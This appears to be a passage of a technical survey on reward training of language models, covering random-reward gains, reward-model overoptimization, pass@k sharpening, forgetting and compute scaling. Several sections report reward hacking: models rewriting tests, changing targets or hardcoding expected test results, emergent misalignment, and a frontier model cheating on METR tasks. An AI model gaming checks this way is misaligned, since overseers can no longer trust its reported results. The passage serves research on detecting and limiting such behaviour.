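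The choice of test may partly explain the gains from random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. This suggests that the problems were in Qwen's training data. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with such rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

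Contamination may not fully explain the gains, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) also reports them beyond contaminated settings. It finds that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, but that lower entropy alone doesn't improve performance. It also notes that small changes in prompt format can shift the baseline accuracy of Qwen-Math models a lot, so some of the measured gain could come from a poor baseline. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

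The effect also depends on how much training the model has already had. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied correct and random rewards to a series of checkpoints. Early pretraining checkpoints barely improved with either. Later pretraining checkpoints improved with correct rewards, but random rewards had little effect. With checkpoints from mid-training, a stage that follows the main pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. An improvement on one model and one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a reward works, unless a run with random rewards fails to produce the same improvement.

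### A reward model in the place of people

The true reward is the other hidden quantity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made it measurable by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called this model's score the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

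They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n doesn't change any parameters, but it defines a new distribution over outputs. They calculated the KL divergence of this distribution from the original as log n − (n − 1)/n.

In both cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gains in true reward fitted

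R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for PPO

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the PPO curve peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and returns to zero at 148. Whatever the constants, PPO's gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and best-of-n's gain disappears at four times that of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

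Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance at any size. Policy size mattered less. The true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, because random errors in the proxy would not cause it. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Outputs that score 2 higher on the proxy then score 1 higher on the true reward on average, so the proxy overstates the gain but the true reward doesn't fall. With unfamiliar outputs, it can fall. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers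 are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't increase the true reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, since PPO reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

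### What later work changed

The curve for PPO also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to results from DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the true reward rises and then falls than they are for any particular formula.

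Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of possible outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses without knowing them. If another policy has a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, its gain in true reward is at most

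K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K), which explains the initial square-root growth.

The comparisons set a separate limit. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M outputs and contains no information about the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average, so the number of comparisons enters only through a logarithm. Together,

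gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound suggests letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, only 37% more for 500 times the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to matter. M and its square root fit far worse. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the advantage of the square root of log M was statistically significant. The results therefore support slow growth well, but its exact form is less certain.

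In these tests, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs that approximates the optimum under a KL penalty, rather than training a policy. Both methods choose among outputs of the starting model, whereas PPO can move towards outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. The largest n was 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) adds theoretical support for the rise and fall. It analyses a soft version of best-of-n with an adjustable preference for high-scoring outputs. An intermediate preference gives the best theoretical bound when the proxy has errors, and the strongest preference gives the best bound when it has none.

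A reward model used as the judge can disagree with people. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the reward model that supplied the true reward agreed with 75.2% of held-out human preferences. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may share mistakes, and that human labels can differ from what people want. Their experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not the source's own errors, so they probably understate the problem in real training.

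### A true reward that can be computed exactly

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. The model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target using each of the given numbers once. For example, it could make 36 from 3, 5 and 7 as (5 + 7) × 3. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The model has cheated when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

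Only two of eight models learned to cheat when Khalifa and colleagues put them directly through reward training. They also tried fine-tuning models before reward training, on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these cheated. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of cases during reward training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Neither had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning. Llama3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even with it.

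Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to change what reward training reinforced. In a follow-up with 2,000 examples, three small models began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples showed cheating than when 5% did. The examples also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on them, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from rewards alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

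This matches the results for the film quote and the locked chest. Reward training reinforces exploiting a loophole, like any other behaviour, once the policy produces it often enough. A weak model can appear safe under a flawed reward only because it never produces outputs that exploit the flaw, and a stronger model trained on the same reward may produce them.

Although the arithmetic task is a toy, models can also have the opportunity to edit tests in real training. Khalifa and colleagues cite independent work that documented this kind of test manipulation in production training environments, including a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic.

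### Hacking on tasks outside the training

Learning to exploit one scorer may change how a model behaves on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating learned on the arithmetic task carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives figures for the same kind of carryover in Qwen3-8B, which was trained on the arithmetic task and then tested on two sets of programming problems whose scorers also had loopholes.

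The method, called GRAFT, directs the unwanted behaviour into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can remove after training. The table shows the share of outputs that exploited the scorer. For the trained model, this share is an average over eight runs.

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| After training, with the adapter | 8.7% | 39.6% |
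| After training, adapter removed | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the model wrote the expected test results into its code, a trick that hadn't appeared in training, so it was doing more than copying one exploit. The spread of cheating varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 7.7 points on HumanEval and 15.1 on LeetCode. Removing the adapter brought cheating back to about its original level without reducing the share of problems solved. A simpler comparison model, trained on LeetCode problems, didn't cheat more than the starting model either, and it outperformed GRAFT on these tests.

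The experiments above cover only programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for wider effects by training reasoning models with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in a narrow subject. The models became misaligned more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The graders gave only a score and no examples of bad behaviour, so the models had to produce that behaviour themselves. Deliberately rewarding wrong answers is a harsher test than leaving a loophole in a scorer, and it may exaggerate the effect of an accidental flaw.

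Models trained only to be helpful showed substantially more misalignment than models with safety training. The paper suggests that the starting model's behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs.

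## Language models measured before and after reward training

With existing language models, researchers can only compare the versions before and after reward training, usually by sampling many outputs from each on the same problems. Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons show that reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

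### How pass@k works and where it misleads

If a single output solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent outputs solves it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Benchmarks report pass@k averaged over many problems. Researchers call the effect of reward training sharpening if it raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, and expansion if it raises both.

Average pass@1 can rise even when a model gets worse at some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 5%. Average pass@1 rises from 37.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@10 falls from 97% to 70%.

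On a single problem, pass@k always rises when p rises. A loss of variety among correct outputs can't lower it, because p is the total probability of all of them. So if average pass@k really falls, training must have reduced the success rate on at least one problem. (Some researchers use the word sharpening differently. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, define it as a growing gap in log-probability between two correct outputs, which can happen while pass@k improves.)

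The true success rates are unknown. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the usual estimator, which generates n outputs per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct output. With ten outputs, one of them correct, and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. It equals the true pass@k on average. Putting c/n into the first formula gives 0.41 instead, and that method is too low on average.

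An estimator that is right on average can still be very noisy. If each output has a 0.001 chance of being correct, pass@256 is 23%, but an experiment with exactly 256 outputs gives an estimate of either 0 or 1. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the estimate for a single problem can move the average by up to 3.3 percentage points.

Guessing is a bigger concern at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. On a four-option multiple-choice question, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A starting model whose guesses vary can therefore score higher than a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer, even if neither can solve the problem.

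Length limits can bias the comparison the other way. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reward-trained model, with its starting model on the same 1,000 prompts. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the starting model's outputs were cut off, and the share fell as the limit rose to 32,000. An unfinished output usually contains no answer, so a short limit makes the starting model look weaker than it is. The paper argues that two crossing curves aren't sufficient evidence of a real crossover, and that researchers should estimate the difference between the models on the same prompts.

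### Starting models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities. The reward-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt per problem (k = 1), but their starting models overtook them at large k. The set of problems a model could solve often shrank during training. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. The starting models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, supervised training on a stronger model's outputs, did add new reasoning patterns.

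*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for several models before and after GRPO. In the table, "mathematics" is an average over six benchmarks, SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and BBH is a broader set of reasoning tasks. The Qwen2.5-7B model was trained only on SynLogic puzzles.

| Model | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@k | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 25.8% → 41.7% | 76.4% → 76.1% | 256 |
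| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 29.4% → 46.5% | 75.9% → 71.6% | 128 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.2% → 23.3% | 68.9% → 69.5% | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | 3.1% → 34.0% | 28.7% → 48.6% | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 42.4% → 54.4% | 94.2% → 86.8% | 128 |

Pass@1 rose in every case, but pass@k fell clearly in two, hardly changed in two and rose by 20 points in one. For the same trained model, pass@k rose on the puzzles it had practised and fell on other reasoning tasks. Many BBH questions are multiple choice, though, so guesses probably account for part of the starting model's 94.2%. Some of the mathematics results also depend on very few problems. The 32-billion-parameter model's drop on AIME 2025, from 50.0% to 43.3%, is a difference of two problems.

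*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats the policy as a mixture of solution strategies shared by all prompts, and training as a reweighting of that mixture. The two-problem example above fits this description if strategy A always solves the first problem and never the second, and strategy B solves the second problem half the time and never the first. Raising the share of A from 50% to 90% then produces the changes in the example. The paper proves that when strategies specialise in this way, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt. If these losses reach the hardest prompts, the pass@k curves must cross.

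The theorem assumes that the prompts share one mixture. A real model's answer depends on the prompt, so the model could learn to use A on the first problem and B on the second, which would improve its results on both. Experiments are needed to determine how far training can separate the prompts.

Another explanation, from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), is that when most groups of samples contain no correct output, the policy can settle on wrong answers before training reinforces a right one. In this account, most of the loss comes from prompts that the starting model solves only occasionally.

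Problems that start out equally hard can end up with different success rates after training, so it is too simple to say that training helps easy problems and harms hard ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* tested whether a problem's starting success rate determines its final rate, and the counts showed that it does not for any pair of models.

### Evidence for expansion

The best-known counterexample is *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty didn't tie the model to its starting point. On many tasks, the trained model did better than the starting model at every k they tested, including some tasks on which the starting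 model never succeeded.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, compares several reward-trained models, including ProRL's, with their starting models. It reports that training usually put more correct answers out of a model's reach than it added. Accuracy rose and the entropy of the final answers fell in every comparison. In ProRL's case, the entropy of individual tokens also rose, so the model varied its wording more while reaching fewer different answers. Token entropy is therefore a poor measure of how many solutions a model is still exploring.

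Differences in training length may explain why some of these results disagree. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes that a policy first concentrates on good outputs it already samples often, which narrows its range, and can later discover better ones, which widens it. In the three-output example from Shang and colleagues' theory, the best output likewise loses probability for a long time before it comes to dominate. If so, a short run would show only the narrowing, but a longer run is not guaranteed to reach the second stage.

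Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, varied how much pretraining a model had before further training. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints during pretraining. They then trained each checkpoint separately with GRPO alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. For the main comparison, they trained on school mathematics problems and tested on GSM8K.

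Direct GRPO worked surprisingly early, raising pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% at a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens. Pass@8 and pass@32 also rose. In the usual order, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes from the supervised stage, not from reward training.

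The reported results for the earliest checkpoints somewhat overstate GRPO's benefit. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, GRPO failed to improve the model with some random seeds, and the results exclude those runs.

### Whether earlier fine-tuning explains the difference

Bansal and colleagues suggest that after supervised fine-tuning the model has already seen solutions to the questions that GRPO uses, so GRPO refines those solutions instead of finding new ones. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate this explanation because both stages of the standard pipeline used the same questions. One could test it by fine-tuning on half of the questions and running GRPO on the other half. If pass@32 still didn't rise, familiarity with the questions couldn't be the reason.

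The same pattern could appear if a model of this size can't easily exceed a certain pass@32, because whichever stage came second would then seem to add nothing. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct GRPO, supervised fine-tuning alone and the two in sequence all reached about the same pass@32, and they differed mainly in which stage produced the gain.

Part of the measured expansion over the starting checkpoint may also come from the models learning to present answers in a format the checker accepts. The early checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions, so Bansal and colleagues gave them eight worked examples in the prompt. The trained models got no examples, but their reward included a term for the answer format.

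Results from other models make it unlikely that sharpening requires a separate supervised stage. Peng and colleagues found that GRPO lowered pass@128 in mathematics by 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model that had no such stage. Its pretraining data may have contained many solved problems of the same kind, which would make this result weaker evidence against the hypothesis, but nobody outside the company can check.

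The two sides also measured pass@k at different values of k. A rise in pass@32 doesn't contradict a fall in pass@256 or pass@1,024, because a model can improve on problems of medium difficulty while losing the ability to solve those it once solved in one of a thousand attempts. Bansal and colleagues have shown that, at moderate k, reward training can do more than sharpen, but they haven't shown that it preserves the rarest successes.

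The size of the gain depended on the pretraining data. On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO did less well relative to supervised fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap and greatly increased the gains from GRPO. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy before and after GRPO but hardly changed the gain.

### Movement among the likeliest next tokens

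To find the source of sharpening, Peng and colleagues tracked the model's next-token probabilities during training. They followed only the few most likely candidates, because at most positions only a few have a noticeable probability. Under GRPO, the top candidate's probability rose and the others' fell in both Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

If K outputs pass through the same point in a text, the expected number of different tokens they continue with is

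Σ_v (1 − (1 − p_v)^K)

where p_v is the probability of token v. With three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ten outputs continue in 2.6 different ways on average. At 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the number drops to 1.7. Extra samples are then less likely to explore another line of reasoning.

Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to the top token getting most of the positive updates, although it also gets most of the penalties. They also cite the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe, in which penalising an unlikely token mostly raises the probability of the most likely one.

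Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@1 of 39.5% whether it trained only on its correct outputs or only on its incorrect ones. But its pass@256, which was 76.4% before training, fell to 72.5% with the correct outputs and rose to 80.3% with the incorrect ones. Rewarding correct outputs evidently narrowed the model more than penalising incorrect ones did. Penalties aren't always sufficient, though. A method that gives correct outputs much less weight left accuracy on SynLogic at 0.8%, below the starting model's 3.1%.

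CaSP modifies GRPO at the tokens where the model is least certain. It spreads part of the probability increase for a correct output across the few most likely tokens. When an output is incorrect, it penalises the sampled token more strongly if that token was the model's most likely choice. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CaSP reached a pass@1 of 43.4% and a pass@256 of 80.5%, both higher than with GRPO. An ordinary entropy bonus, which spreads probability over all tokens, reached 39.8% and 78.1%.

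Applying CaSP to every token lowered pass@1 by 9.3 points, so the choice of tokens matters. CaSP also can't recover a useful continuation that has dropped out of the top few candidates.

### Training for pass@k directly

Developers who care about large k can put pass@k into the training objective. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the best policy for pass@k minus a KL penalty of strength β. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At the optimum, therefore, a correct output counts as if its reward were

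k(1 − p\*)^(k−1)

where p\* is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. For k = 4, this factor is 2.9 at a success rate of 10%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. Once a prompt is easy, further improvement is worth almost nothing, so the objective stops pushing.

The optimal success rate follows from the starting rate p_ref by solving

k(1 − p\*)^(k−1) = β log( [p\*/(1 − p\*)] / [p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] )

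The table gives the solutions for β = 0.5.

| Starting success rate | Optimum for pass@1 | Optimum for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

Training for pass@4 more than triples the final success rate on the hardest prompt but barely changes it on the easiest. A success rate that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, as it does at any optimum under a KL penalty.

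The multiplier is the same for every output to a given prompt, so developers can estimate p_ref once from the starting model. They can then use an ordinary algorithm with rescaled rewards, without generating k outputs per prompt at every step. For algorithms such as DPO, which have no explicit reward, they can vary β by prompt instead.

Matrenok and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH and tested them on AIME 2026, which is newer than both models. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the number of test attempts grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gave lower pass@1 than ordinary training but better results with many attempts. The same happened with DPO, and with code generation scored by the share of tests passed. In a validation test, their single-output method performed about as well as PKPO, a dedicated pass@k algorithm that needs at least k outputs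 per prompt.

Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off with an earlier pass@k method. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 39.8% at pass@1 and 80.1% at pass@256, while GRPO scored 41.7% and 76.1%. So the amount of sharpening depends partly on the objective developers choose. Matrenok and colleagues caution that a higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model has found strategies outside its starting distribution.

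Bansal and colleagues got a related result without a pass@k objective. At every step, they averaged an update from GRPO with one from supervised fine-tuning. This gave the highest pass@32 of all their methods that used one solution per question, but pass@1 was again lower.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training on a new task can also make a model lose unrelated abilities, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared reward training with supervised fine-tuning on the same starting models, using many settings for each. The language-model tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. At equal accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained models kept more of their earlier abilities.

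Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs had shifted from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fit both training methods, explaining 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments.

A small example shows why reward training tends to move a model less than supervised training does. The earlier policy gives two correct outputs probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one 0.6. Among policies that are always right, the one with the smallest KL divergence from this starting model keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the supervised dataset contains only the second correct output, a perfect fit puts all the probability there,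 and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. The plain policy gradient widens the ratio between the correct outputs, but when it has reduced the wrong output to 1%, the divergence is only about 1.02.

This explanation is more about the training data than the loss. Supervised training on a dataset with the 3-to-1 ratio would also lead to the nearest policy. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the image experiment, where supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reward training.

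Karan, Chen and Du (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Finetuning with Sampling*. They start from an expert's solution and let the model rewrite parts of it while it can see the original. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm accepts or rejects each rewrite, favouring versions that are more probable under the starting model. In theory, this never moves the distribution of solutions further from the starting model's distribution, and in the limit it produces the starting model's distribution restricted to solutions equivalent to the expert's. They then run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions.

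The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B trained on the harder MATH problems. The score for earlier abilities is the average of three tests in chemistry, general knowledge and science.

| Training | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| Supervised, original solutions | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| Supervised, rewritten solutions | 49.5% | 42.0% |

Rewriting the data removed nearly all of the forgetting, and the difference between the last two rows is too small to rank them on earlier abilities. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning need not cause more forgetting. But it is Karan and colleagues' only comparison with GRPO, and the ordinary supervised baseline was weak, since training on the original solutions failed even at the new task.

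In chemistry and medicine, the researchers compared their method with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the expert's answer. Their method caused slightly less forgetting in both subjects. After chemistry training, the average of five earlier tests fell from 60.3% to 58.6%. (The paper gives the starting average as 59.7%, which doesn't match its five scores.) After medical training it fell to 51.6%, so staying closer to the starting model didn't prevent a large loss. Asking the model to rewrite the solutions once, without the accept-or-reject rule, gave nearly the same average, 51.2%.

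Bansal and colleagues also found that, with ordinary datasets, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while direct GRPO left it about the same. However, reward training offers no protection if the reward is bad, as the collapse of OLMo 3 under random rewards showed.

### Saturating curves for reward training

Pretraining losses follow power laws, but a success rate can't rise above 100%, so a curve for reward training has to level off. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted

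R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute used, R_0 the starting success rate, and A the ceiling. The model has made half of its eventual gain at C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. For one model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run predicted its success rate up to 100,000.

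Khatri and colleagues found that some training choices change the ceiling, while others, such as how the loss is averaged and how advantages are normalised, mainly change how quickly a run approaches it. Comparing methods in short runs can therefore favour one with a lower ceiling. Suppose two methods start at 30% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its halfway point at 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first is at 45% and the second is at 38%. They are level at 8,000, and after 16,000 the second is ahead by 62% to 58%.

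A fit to a very short run can't reveal this. While C is much smaller than C_mid, the curve is close to

R_0 + (A − R_0) (C/C_mid)^B

so the data determine only the ratio (A − R_0)/C_mid^B. A high ceiling reached slowly looks the same as a low one reached quickly. The prediction becomes trustworthy only after the run has begun to level off.

Even a well-fitted curve predicts only the average success rate on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, not pass@k, forgetting or performance on other tasks. The two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained only on correct outputs and the other only on incorrect ones, had the same pass@1, but their pass@256 differed by nearly 8 points. If the scorer has a loophole, the curve predicts the proxy reward, which can keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

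### Cheating by a frontier model

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't regard either figure as robust, but the gap shows that the model cheated so often on the longer tasks that the estimate depended mainly on how cheating was counted.

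METR tested a finished model rather than checkpoints from before and after each training stage, so its measurement doesn't identify which training signal caused the cheating. A test suite with a loophole or a reward model that gave high scores to false claims of success could have reinforced the behaviour. Supervised examples could also have introduced it, as in the *Countdown-Code* experiments. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to repeat parts of the training with one signal changed at a time and measure how often each version cheats.
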